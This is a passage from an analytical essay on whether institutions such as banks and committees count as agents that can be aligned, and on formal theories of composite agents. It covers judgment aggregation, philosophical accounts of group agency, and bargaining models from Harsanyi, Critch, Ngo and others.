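Each member applies the policy correctly, but the committee rejects the loan even though a majority finds that each condition for approval is met. A and B find the income sufficient, A and C find the collateral sufficient, and only A finds both sufficient. The committee therefore cannot give the rejected applicant a reason that most of its members accept.

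This is the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together. For example, a court may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it before deciding whether the defendant is liable.

Majority voting can also produce inconsistent decisions in groups that never vote on reasons and conclusions together. Pettit imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on other things. Every member may have a consistent budget in mind, yet the three majority votes can commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes. Any group that keeps a record of its decisions will eventually face a question that its past decisions have already settled.

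### The impossibility theorem

Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no method of combining judgments can meet all of a short list of conditions. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who must judge two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". For the committee, P is "the income is sufficient" and Q is "the collateral is sound", so "P and Q" means that the loan qualifies.

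They assume that each member's judgments have three properties, and they want the group's judgments to have them too:

- Completeness: for every proposition under consideration, one accepts either it or its negation.
- Consistency: one never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: one accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others one accepts.

They also place three conditions on the method that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

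- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's judgments have the three properties above.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their sets of judgments, so no member has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

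The theorem is that no method satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always giving the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

The committee's votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. A and B support P, A and C support Q, and B and C support "not both P and Q". Each proposition has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them.

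Suppose the group accepts P, Q, and "not both P and Q". Since it accepts P and Q, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts the third proposition. Now suppose it accepts none of the three. Because it does not accept "not both P and Q", completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none.

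Adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, gives larger odd-numbered groups with the same majority judgments. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "P and Q" and half its negation. The group then has to accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

A group that wants rational unity must therefore give something up. List and Pettit describe several options. Members could discuss the application until their views are closer together. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The committee cannot form such a line. Only A accepts "P and Q", so A must stand at one end. But the votes on income require B to stand next to A, and the votes on collateral require C to stand next to A,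 which would put A in the middle.

The committee could also drop anonymity and let a chair decide, as companies rely on their directors. Or it could give up completeness by accepting only propositions with very strong support. List proved that a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members guarantees consistency when there are *k* propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. With three propositions, more than two-thirds of the members must agree, which in a committee of three means everybody. This committee would therefore reach no judgment on income, collateral or the loan. If the ten-day limit applied, the loan would be refused by default, without the committee having decided to refuse it.

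It is less clear how much the theorem reveals about real groups. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's conditions are neither natural descriptions of how groups judge nor rules that groups ought to follow. This doubt is reasonable for systematicity in particular, since few committees treat reasons and verdicts alike, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. But groups that violate systematicity don't refute the theorem. They may be avoiding inconsistency in one of the ways the theorem leaves open.

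### A decision most members reject

The most familiar way to drop systematicity is to use a premise-based procedure. The committee votes only on income and collateral, and the policy then determines whether to approve the loan. Income and collateral each pass by two votes to one, so the committee approves the loan. Its judgments are now consistent, and it can give reasons for them. But two of its three members, B and C, think it should have rejected the loan.

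The group's approval of the loan cannot be a summary of what most members think about it. According to the philosopher Moen, defenders of group agency infer that if few or none of the members hold a judgment, it must belong to the group itself.

In the loan committee example, A favours the loan, so a critic could say that A simply won. An example from Pettit avoids this problem. Three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has two votes in its favour, so under the premise-based procedure the company decides to buy. When the company makes this decision, no worker intends it to buy the protection. The workers will form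 intentions to carry out the decision only because the company has made it.

Pettit accepts that if one copied all the workers' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure, one would also copy all the company's judgments. The company's judgments depend entirely on its members, but they need not resemble the members' own judgments.

A vote of this kind is weak evidence of agency by itself. A spreadsheet could take the same six answers on income and collateral and print "approve", and nobody would credit it with a view about the loan. How the group uses its judgment afterwards is better evidence. Pettit contrasts a political party with the general public. Polls may find that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending, but nobody can sensibly accuse the public of contradicting itself, because it has no way to notice the conflict and fix it. A party can do both, either by cutting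 its spending plans to fit its promise on tax or by openly withdrawing the promise. Pettit argues that a party would lose its credibility if it withdrew promises whenever they became inconvenient, so its past judgments usually have to guide its later ones.

Critics reply that members can manipulate these procedures. B wants the committee to reject the loan and can see that an honest vote will lead to approval. If B falsely votes that the income is insufficient, the committee finds it insufficient by two votes to one and so rejects the loan. The committee's official judgment about income would be misleading, because explaining the rejection requires knowing what B wanted and how B expected the others to vote.

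This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a group's official reasons as the real explanation of its conduct. A group can be consistent while a member uses its procedure to get a different result. The group can still have judgments, since the bank will now treat the income as insufficient and may do so in later cases.

On List and Pettit's account, the group as organised by its procedures is what can be aligned or misaligned. An auditor who asked B and C about the loan would wrongly expect a rejection. The auditor would also need to know how the committee combines its votes. The board could turn the approval into a rejection by changing this procedure, without changing anyone's mind about income or collateral.

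### Ludwig's case against group agents

Kirk Ludwig explains the same facts without group agents in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). When two people paint a house together, there is one event, the painting, and it has two agents. Ludwig extends this analysis to institutions. To say that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional is to say that there was such a ruling and that its agents were the members of the court at the time. They were members because enough people accepted the rules that made them so. John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, is therefore one of the ruling's agents. On this account, the committee need not be a fourth agent. B and C could be agents of an approval they voted against, because they took part in a procedure whose results they accept.

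Ludwig's account gives strange results about who belongs to an institution. Bratman, in a review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, notes that Ludwig takes a corporation's members to be its shareholders. When a bank lends money, the agents therefore include a pensioner who owns ten shares but not a manager who owns none. Ludwig also requires members to accept the institution's rules, which means intending, with others, that it work as the rules describe. A judge who works only for the salary would not qualify. Presumably most AI agents in the lending division would not qualify either, although they do much of its work.

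Bratman proposes a looser requirement, under which people can count as members if they follow the rules for their own reasons, provided those reasons come from arrangements that others intend, such as a salary. The judge would then count as a member again, and software might too.

Ludwig denies that institutions are agents mainly because having an intention requires a large web of other attitudes. Someone who intends to catch a train must have beliefs about stations, times, tickets and much else. A committee has few attitudes by comparison. List and Pettit would answer that a group has enough of them if it keeps its judgments consistent over time. Bratman questions whether every agent needs such a large web. Perhaps human agency is only one kind of agency, and institutions have another kind that requires fewer attitudes.

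Bratman also doubts that Ludwig's analysis gives us reason to deny that group agents exist. Philosophers often explain a person's action as a movement caused by the person's beliefs and desires, without concluding that nobody acts. An account of what people do when an institution acts could likewise explain what institutional action is. Roth (2023), in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, describes how Bratman later developed such an account from individual planning and social rules. According to *Bratman on institutional agency*, this account is too modest about what groups are to explain what evidence an institution has, what it believes, or the reasons for which it acts. People need these notions to ask whether a bank knew that it was turning away good borrowers.

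If Ludwig is right, "the bank is misaligned" can still be true, but it describes many people and the rules that connect them. Their joint conduct can fit or breach the board's policy. However, nobody could explain a breach by citing a goal of the bank's that is separate from its members' goals.

### Dennett and prediction

Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and well. Taking this stance toward a chess computer means assuming that it wants to win, working out what it has reason to do, and expecting it to do that. The design stance, which relies on how the program should work, is harder to use, and the physical stance, which relies on studying the circuits, is harder still.

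Many companies seem to pass this test. A rival can predict that a bank will match a cut in interest rates to keep its customers, without knowing who sets the rates or what they are like. The prediction may hold even if the bank replaces all the people involved. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's order for shares by tracking every particle, but who would miss that many different movements would have amounted to the same order. Someone who follows only the bank's individual emails and meetings might similarly miss that different ones would have led to the same rate cut.

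If Dennett is right, Velasquez's contrast between real and as-if intentions is much weaker, because having an intention is just fitting the pattern. But this view risks counting too many things as agents. A rock rolls downhill just as it would if it wanted to reach the bottom, but gravity predicts its path at least as well, so attributing a desire to the rock adds nothing.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent instead of a device by comparing how well two descriptions fit its behaviour. The first is the goal that best explains the behaviour, assuming the system usually takes the best action for that goal and occasionally acts at random. The second is the best mechanical rule linking the system's inputs to its outputs.

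It also matters *which* goal one attributes to a group. The lending division's lower approval rate for newcomers fits the goal of lending soundly and quickly with too few clerks, but it also fits the goal of keeping newcomers out. The bank could test these explanations by hiring more clerks. If the gap closes and the division does nothing to restore it, then keeping newcomers out was a bad explanation. A division trying to exclude them would probably find another way, such as asking them for extra documents.

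### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to choices an observer makes. They start from four conditions for agency: an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

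The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or as an object the person is touching. Likewise, an outside firm that supplies credit records could be part of the lending division or part of its environment. Whether the division is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. The refusals might seem to come from the clerks' queue or from the managers' decision about how many staff to employ.

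Abel and colleagues point to a standard problem in inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally, so observers need another principle to choose between possible goals. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. One observer could say that the division adapts because it treats complete and incomplete files differently, while another could say it follows the same fixed rule throughout.

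These examples make a good case that agency depends on a frame, but the paper also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which is harder to accept. It leaves open how to choose one and suggests that predictive power might help. Some frames are clearly worse than others for a given purpose. A frame that counted only half the loan committee as part of the agent would make the committee's decisions very hard to predict. Speed is also relative to a frame, but to enforce a speed limit, it has to be measured relative to the road.

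The court can fine the driver because the law has already settled that speed means speed relative to the road. People who want to align an institution need a similar agreement about its boundary. Without one, a bank could blame the records firm when unfair refusals come to light, but count the same firm as part of itself when boasting of its efficiency. The boundary can be a human choice rather than a fact of nature and still pick out a definite agent, but people have to choose it before they see the results.

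### A crowd, an ant colony, a market and a company

Four very different collectives bring out how the accounts disagree.

| Account | Crowd | Ant colony | Market | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal decision structure makes a group an agent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Representations, motivations and action make a group an agent | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, if its judgments stay consistent |
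| Only members act | Only people act | No group agent | Only the traders act | Only people act |
| A group is an agent if treating it as one predicts it well | Rarely | Yes, for foraging | Sometimes | Often |

When people in a park run for shelter from the rain, "the crowd wanted to stay dry" summarises what each person wanted. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought all talk of group attitudes was like this, so that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means saying that most workers are. His account works well for crowds, but it doesn't fit some groups, such as the workers who bought safety equipment that none of them favoured.

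Ants lay chemical trails when they carry food and follow trails that other ants have laid, so trails to good sources grow stronger while the rest fade. If someone moves the food, the colony redirects its workers. The trails could count as a representation of where the food is, which the colony uses to serve a fairly stable end. An ant colony may therefore meet List's definition, even though it takes no votes and never makes a judgment in words. It lacks French's decision structure, and it doesn't fit Ludwig's account either, since ants presumably do not intend to do anything together. The colony is a useful counterexample to the view that group agency must come from human-style deliberation, though one could still call it a mechanism with many parts if a mechanical rule predicts its behavior equally well.

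Markets also carry information, because a bad harvest raises the price of wheat and bakers respond by using less. But it is much harder to say what a market wants. Economists can predict prices from what buyers and sellers want, without assuming that the market has a goal of its own. If the government bans a trade, sellers may find a way around the ban, but each does so for their own profit. Describing what "the market wants" sometimes helps predict prices, but if it predicts them no better than supply and demand, it gives little reason to count the market as an agent.

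Companies are the best candidates for groups that count as one agent. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a company has knowledge in its documents and its employees' minds, makes plans, and checks individual decisions against its goals before acting on them. He gives Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member. Ludwig could agree that Apple was distinct from Jobs and say that other people at Apple removed him, so the example doesn't show which of the two views is right.

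Kuipers adds that independence comes in degrees, since a tiny company is hardly distinguishable from its founder. He also doubts that any company is conscious or has a conscience. None of the accounts that recognise group agents requires consciousness, so a bank could be an agent in their sense and still lack anything like the internal perspective that the Axionic essays require.

The lending division falls between the market and the company. It has official aims and a chain of command, and it acts on its AI agents' estimates, so it looks like an agent when it sets a deadline or approves a loan. The lower approval rate for newcomers is more like a market price, since nobody set it. A group can be an agent in some of what it does and not in the rest, and the board's policy on equal treatment applies to both.

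## Formal theories of agents made of agents

A bank contains divisions, and the divisions contain people and software. If several of these count as agents, a single definition of alignment would be useful, one that covers both whether a clerk serves the division and whether the division serves the bank. A few researchers are looking for mathematics that would allow this. Their theories are mostly sketches, but the researchers have proved some exact results about when agents can combine into a larger agent.

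### Kulveit's three requirements

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that alignment research lacks a good formal description of agents composed of other agents, such as a company and its departments. The description would have to meet three requirements:

- A group and its members are the same type of mathematical object. If agents vote and the result is a "contract", the theory fails, because a contract is not an agent.
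- The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and groups that gain agency at their members' expense.
- The objects represent something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A company might want its employees to be more loyal, for example.

A theory that meets the first requirement is called scale-free because it works the same way at every level. In a comment under Kulveit's post, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A theory with three layers that each do something different would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

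Kulveit thinks existing theories only partly meet the requirements. Cartesian Frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism, represents actions better than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, comes closer because it treats a goal as a kind of belief that the agent makes true by acting. Kulveit compares the situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about strategy but had no shared mathematics for it. A good theory of composite agents might even define what it means for a group to be kind to its members, or for a divided person to settle an inner conflict fairly.

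### Two agents and two coins

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a toy model in a review under Kulveit's post. In the model, an agent makes a decision, and this decision and the state of the world together fix the probability of each outcome. One can ascribe an intention to the agent if its decision is the *only* best one for some combination of beliefs and goals. Formally, the decision *d*\* must be the unique maximum, over all available decisions *d*, of

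E[*u*(*o*)], with *w* drawn from ζ(*d*) and *o* drawn from *G*(*d*, *w*).

The utility function *u* gives each outcome *o* a number for how much the agent wants it. ζ(*d*) is what the agent believes about the world *w* if it decides on *d*, and *G* is the process that produces outcomes. The same test works for any set of agents if their decisions together count as one decision and everyone outside the set counts as part of the world.

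Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the coin. The coin can be the unique best decision for each of them. The first agent might want the two results to match and believe that the second will anticipate a definite choice and do the opposite. Choosing heads or tails would then never lead to a match, but tossing the coin would half the time. The second agent might want the results to differ and believe that the first will copy any definite choice.

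The pair, however, cannot intend the two coin tosses. Tossing both coins gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, so the expected utility is the average of the four outcomes' utilities. The pair could do at least as well by directly choosing the outcome with the highest utility, so no utility function makes the two coin tosses the unique best decision. If both agents choose heads instead, the pair can have an intention, since a utility function that values only two heads makes this choice the unique best.

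This is an exact case where the members have intentions and their group has none, so one could ask whether each member's intention is right but not whether the pair's is. The result depends on the model containing only the pair. If an opponent were trying to guess the pair's choices, and the outcomes included whether the guess was right, tossing coins could be the pair's unique best decision too.

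The test is also lenient, because if a group passes it, so does every member. One can attribute to each member the group's utility function and the belief that everyone else will do their part. A clerk who helps carry out a decision she hates could therefore count as intending it. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

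### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have a standard answer to what a coalition of rational agents would want. They usually model a rational agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which assigns each outcome a utility and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent behaves this way if its preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms. Under the most disputed axiom, independence, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.

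John Harsanyi applied this to groups in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three assumptions. The members' preferences satisfy the axioms, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If all members are indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if at least one member prefers an option and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it. Then for every lottery *p*, the group's utility *W* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

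*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*, with every weight *a* positive.

Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. A 50-50 mixture of two lotteries gives each member the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the same must hold for the group. The function from the members' utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

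Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which economists have since corrected. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a self-contained version of the corrected proof. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that even if a group only nearly respects unanimity, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

This seems to be what Kulveit asks for, because a coalition of expected-utility maximisers is another expected-utility maximiser. Its goal is definite once someone chooses the members' weights, but the theorem does not determine them. Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights also mean little without a fixed scale for each member's utility. Doubling all of one member's utilities and halving that member's weight leaves the coalition's goal unchanged.

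### Ten cakes

Ngo thinks that merging into one expected-utility maximiser is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each one's utility equals the number of cakes he or she gets. They build an agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.51 and Bob's a weight of 0.49. If Alice gets *x* cakes, the agent's utility is

0.51*x* + 0.49(10 − *x*) = 4.9 + 0.02*x*.

This grows with *x*, so Alice gets all ten cakes, and Bob would get them all if the weights were reversed. With equal weights, the agent's utility is 5 however it divides the cakes, so it has no reason to prefer an even split, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them.

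One can also multiply the two shares instead of adding them. The product *x*(10 − *x*) is largest, at 25, when each gets five cakes. More generally, one can maximise a geometric average, which raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Alice's share of the cakes then equals her weight.

| Weight on Alice | Cakes for Alice and Bob, weighted sum | Cakes for Alice and Bob, geometric average |
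|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 and 10 | 4.9 and 5.1 |
| 0.50 | Any split | 5 and 5 |
| 0.51 | 10 and 0 | 5.1 and 4.9 |

The geometric average looks much more like something Alice and Bob would agree to. With equal weights, it is also John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. But it breaks the independence axiom. If there is one cake and nobody can cut it, an agent that multiplies expected utilities prefers tossing a coin for it (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) to giving it to either person (1 × 0 = 0), whereas an expected-utility maximiser can never prefer a lottery to both of its possible results.

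Garrabrant thinks we should drop the independence axiom. His example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who must move to either Atlanta or Boston. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California that he would love. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their choice between the two cities, which independence forbids. Yet the agreement seems fair, since Bob was already likely to get what he wanted.

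One reader replied that the couple could do better by going to Boston and having Bob compensate Alice. That is right if Bob has some way to compensate her, but Garrabrant chose a decision as large as where to spend one's life because people often have no way to compensate each other for one that large. The example shows that two reasonable people might refuse to merge into an agent that follows independence, though it doesn't show that independence is a bad rule for individuals.

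### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

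No robot with fixed weights will carry it out. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, splitting it scores 20. Giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, so she gets the whole red cake only if *r* is at least two-thirds. Likewise, Bob gets the whole green cake only if *r* is at most one-third.

The solution is to let the weights change. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that unless a machine serving two people follows two rules, some other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The machine must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it must give more weight to whoever's beliefs better predict its observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, because she gave red nine times the probability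 that Bob did.

Economists have proved related limits. According to Mongin and Pivato, if two people want different things and form their own probabilities, then apart from some special cases, a group that respects their unanimous preferences can satisfy the usual axioms only if their probabilities are identical. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who find several probability distributions plausible. Under its assumptions, every member can have some weight only if at least one distribution is among the most plausible for all of them.

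Under Critch's rule, a coalition's priorities shift with events nobody can foresee, but the rule itself is fixed in advance. If the members agree on the rule and their starting weights, there is a fact about whether the machine is following it. The alignment target can therefore be well defined even though no single utility function describes the machine throughout.

### A coalition as a procedure

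In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo proposes understanding an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, which he calls subagents. A person's goals can be subagents that bargain with one another, and companies and countries can similarly be coalitions. The United States, for example, began as a coalition of states and has since had to balance their rights against the benefits of central power.

Ngo has two further worries about merging. First, Alice and Bob can usually learn each other's utilities only by asking, and each gains by exaggerating. Second, whoever loses a coin toss for all the cakes has a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo therefore thinks that agents who cannot guarantee one another's honesty would agree on an *incentive-compatible* procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose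 a piece. The cutter has a reason to cut evenly, and neither has to know how much the other likes cake.

For bigger coalitions, Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of decision-making.

The coalition would form its beliefs through prediction markets. Subagents trade shares that pay out if some event happens, so the price of a share serves as the coalition's probability for that event. Anyone who spots inconsistent prices can profit by trading until the inconsistency disappears. This is an advantage over majority voting, which can leave a loan committee with contradictory judgments. The market reaches consistency partly by giving richer traders more influence.

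Subagents would bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner would keep the reward the plan earns. One subagent has to control all the steps because, although a prediction can be useful in isolation, half of one plan combined with half of another may be worse than either. A rational subagent won't bid more than it expects to earn from the plan, but one reader objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and gain later.

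Subagents would settle values by voting, because no later event shows that a value was correct, so a market would have nothing to pay out on. Ngo favours a random ballot, which draws one vote at random and adopts the option it names. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents each give their own favourite a utility of 1, the other's favourite 0, and a compromise 0.7. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.7 if both vote for the compromise. However, a subagent that votes for its own favourite while the other votes for the compromise can expect 0.85, so the compromise needs some form of enforcement.

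The whole arrangement would have beliefs, given by the market's prices, and goals, given by the votes. It would therefore meet Kulveit's first requirement, that it be an agent and not merely a contract. Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like it. He sees Critch's result as support, since members whose influence rises with the accuracy of their predictions are in effect betting with one another. But nobody has proved the hypothesis, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

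### Objections to coalitional agency

Some readers thought that Ngo had misjudged what a truly linear maximiser would accept. If Alice's utility is exactly proportional to her cakes, she doesn't mind risk, so she will prefer an even chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes to a certain share. Suppose she and Bob have a budget that buys ten cakes for one of them or eleven for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes are cheaper. Spending half the budget on each gives each an expected 5.25 cakes. An agent that adds their utilities with equal weights will spend everything on the cheaper cakes, which gives each an expected 5.5. Alice and Bob should both prefer that agent's choice, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

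If people *do* mind ending up with nothing, their utility is not linear. Each extra cake then adds less than the one before, and a weighted sum gives a sensible split. With logarithmic utilities, a weighted sum divides the ten cakes exactly as the geometric average does with linear ones. This greatly weakens the cake example. All-or-nothing splits seem absurd largely because hardly anybody values cakes linearly, as Alice and Bob are supposed to.

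Ngo accepted these points but replied that the merger fails when bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob would have reason to lie about how much their cakes cost. Whoever ended up with nothing would want to leave. An ally of Alice could offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, diverting Bob's money to her.

Another reader argued that two AI systems would always choose a merger that could not be made better for both of them, and that such mergers produce an expected-utility maximiser. Ngo answered that a perfectly consistent merged agent often requires one party to hand over all its power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with that much power. A possible solution is for the two systems to jointly supervise the building of a successor and then transfer their resources to it. Ngo replied that this works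 only if their goals are written explicitly in their code, whereas today's neural networks have no readable utility function to merge.

The enforcement problem seems a better reason to doubt mergers than the cake example. It applies even more strongly to human institutions, because a bank, for example, can't directly inspect what its managers want.

One can also object to the search for a single theory that applies at every level. Natural selection acts mostly on whole organisms. The parts of a body live or die together, so selection strongly favors cooperation among them, while people in a community have partly separate fates. Groups small enough for everyone to know each other also work differently from larger ones, which need bureaucracy. If these differences are deep, a mathematical theory that treats a cell, a clerk and a ministry alike may leave out what makes large institutions hard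 to align.

### What has been proved about composite agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) presents the most developed mathematics that meets Kulveit's first requirement. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, based on the idea from active inference that an agent predicts what it aims to bring about. A composite agent is also a distribution, and the main rule for forming it from its members' distributions is the logarithmic pool. For two equally weighted members, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

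A member's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome. The member benefits from joining if its expected score is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

| | Café | Pub | Noodle bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colleague | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Second colleague | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 95.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Simple average | 70% | 15% | 15% |

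The pool puts most of its probability on the café, which both colleagues like, because each nearly rules out the other's second choice. This raises each colleague's expected score from about −0.62 to −0.53. The simple average lowers it to −1.47 because it gives each of them a 15 per cent chance of a lunch they can't stand.

Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off, however many members there are. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which is also how Ngo's random ballot works. In this model, any gain from the ballot would therefore have to come from the deals members make before they vote. The logarithmic pool has the same limitation for two agents who disagree about only two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes it can benefit everyone.

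Some of their other results limit what one can infer about one level from another. A group can gain from joining a larger composite while one of its own members loses. Some agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits them all. One can also split any agent into any number of different subagents, two or more, whose pool is exactly the original, so the composite's behaviour does not reveal what its parts are. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the subagents in their model correspond to identifiable parts of a real neural network.

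The model also fits institutions awkwardly because it uses one probability distribution for both what an agent expects and what it seeks. A bank expects some borrowers to default but doesn't want them to, so the model needs some way to separate expectations from goals before it can describe a bank.

### What a coalition's target would require

The formal theories would matter to someone who wants the lending division's *goals* to fit those of the bank or its customers, but nobody needs them to judge the division's conduct against the board's policy.

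That person would need a rule for which parts count as members. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports Ngo's suggestion that a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A clerk would meet this test, but the ten-day limit would not. The theory would also have to derive definite goals from the members and their procedure, so that two people who analysed the same division correctly could not reach opposite answers. It would have to do this even when members lie, and explain what happens to the goals when members leave.

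The existing results provide parts of this. Lee and colleagues' pool is unique once the members' distributions and weights are given, but someone still has to choose the weights. Critch's rule updates the weights, but it assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and stay the same. Ngo's procedure is meant to handle dishonest members, but there is no proof that it does. On a page describing projects for new researchers, Ngo still says that existing theories are poor at describing how agents merge with or threaten one another.

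Large groups might have very simple goals. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that collectives of more than about a thousand people cannot share complex values, because their members communicate too little to know what they all accept. The members instead fall back on the one aim everybody can guess, which is to keep the group going. The notes cite communist states that turned to nationalism, and contrast them with Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted almost 1,500 years, mostly as a small family business. These are a few selected cases, and a large organisation can write down values that its members could never have worked out in conversation. But if the conjecture is right, a large bank could, under a formal theory, have a definite goal, survival, and nothing that corresponds to treating newcomers fairly.

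## Whether a large institution can understand, endorse and revise what it does

The second premise of the Axionic argument is that a coalition past some size has no internal perspective. According to the argument, this means that the coalition cannot understand, endorse or revise what it does. But an institution without a single point of view might still do all three, each in a different part of the institution. Auditors might notice that a rule causes harm, a board might decide whether the harm is acceptable, and managers might then change the rule. Testing the premise means asking what would count as each ability in an institution, and whether any large institution has it.

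### Understanding split between departments

To understand its conduct, an institution would have to notice when it departs from its standard. The invented lending division has all the information it needs to do this. The first AI agent records which files lack foreign documents, the clerks know that they handle complete files first, the managers know how many files reach the ten-day limit, and the board knows its own policy on equal treatment. But nobody has put these facts together, so nobody knows that the division is refusing newcomers who would have repaid.

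In 1987 an American appeals court treated scattered facts like these as knowledge when it upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. This standard discourages banks from keeping their staff ignorant, but it is a poor account of understanding. It implies that the lending division already knows it treats newcomers unequally, although nobody there is in a position to act on that knowledge.

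*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the wider economy, and concludes that the system was "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe. The example shows that an institution can achieve things its members don't understand, but not that the institution understands them. Suppose the harvest fails and the scribes go on issuing the usual rations. Every entry is correct, but the system won't detect the coming famine unless someone compares the remaining grain with the months until the next harvest.

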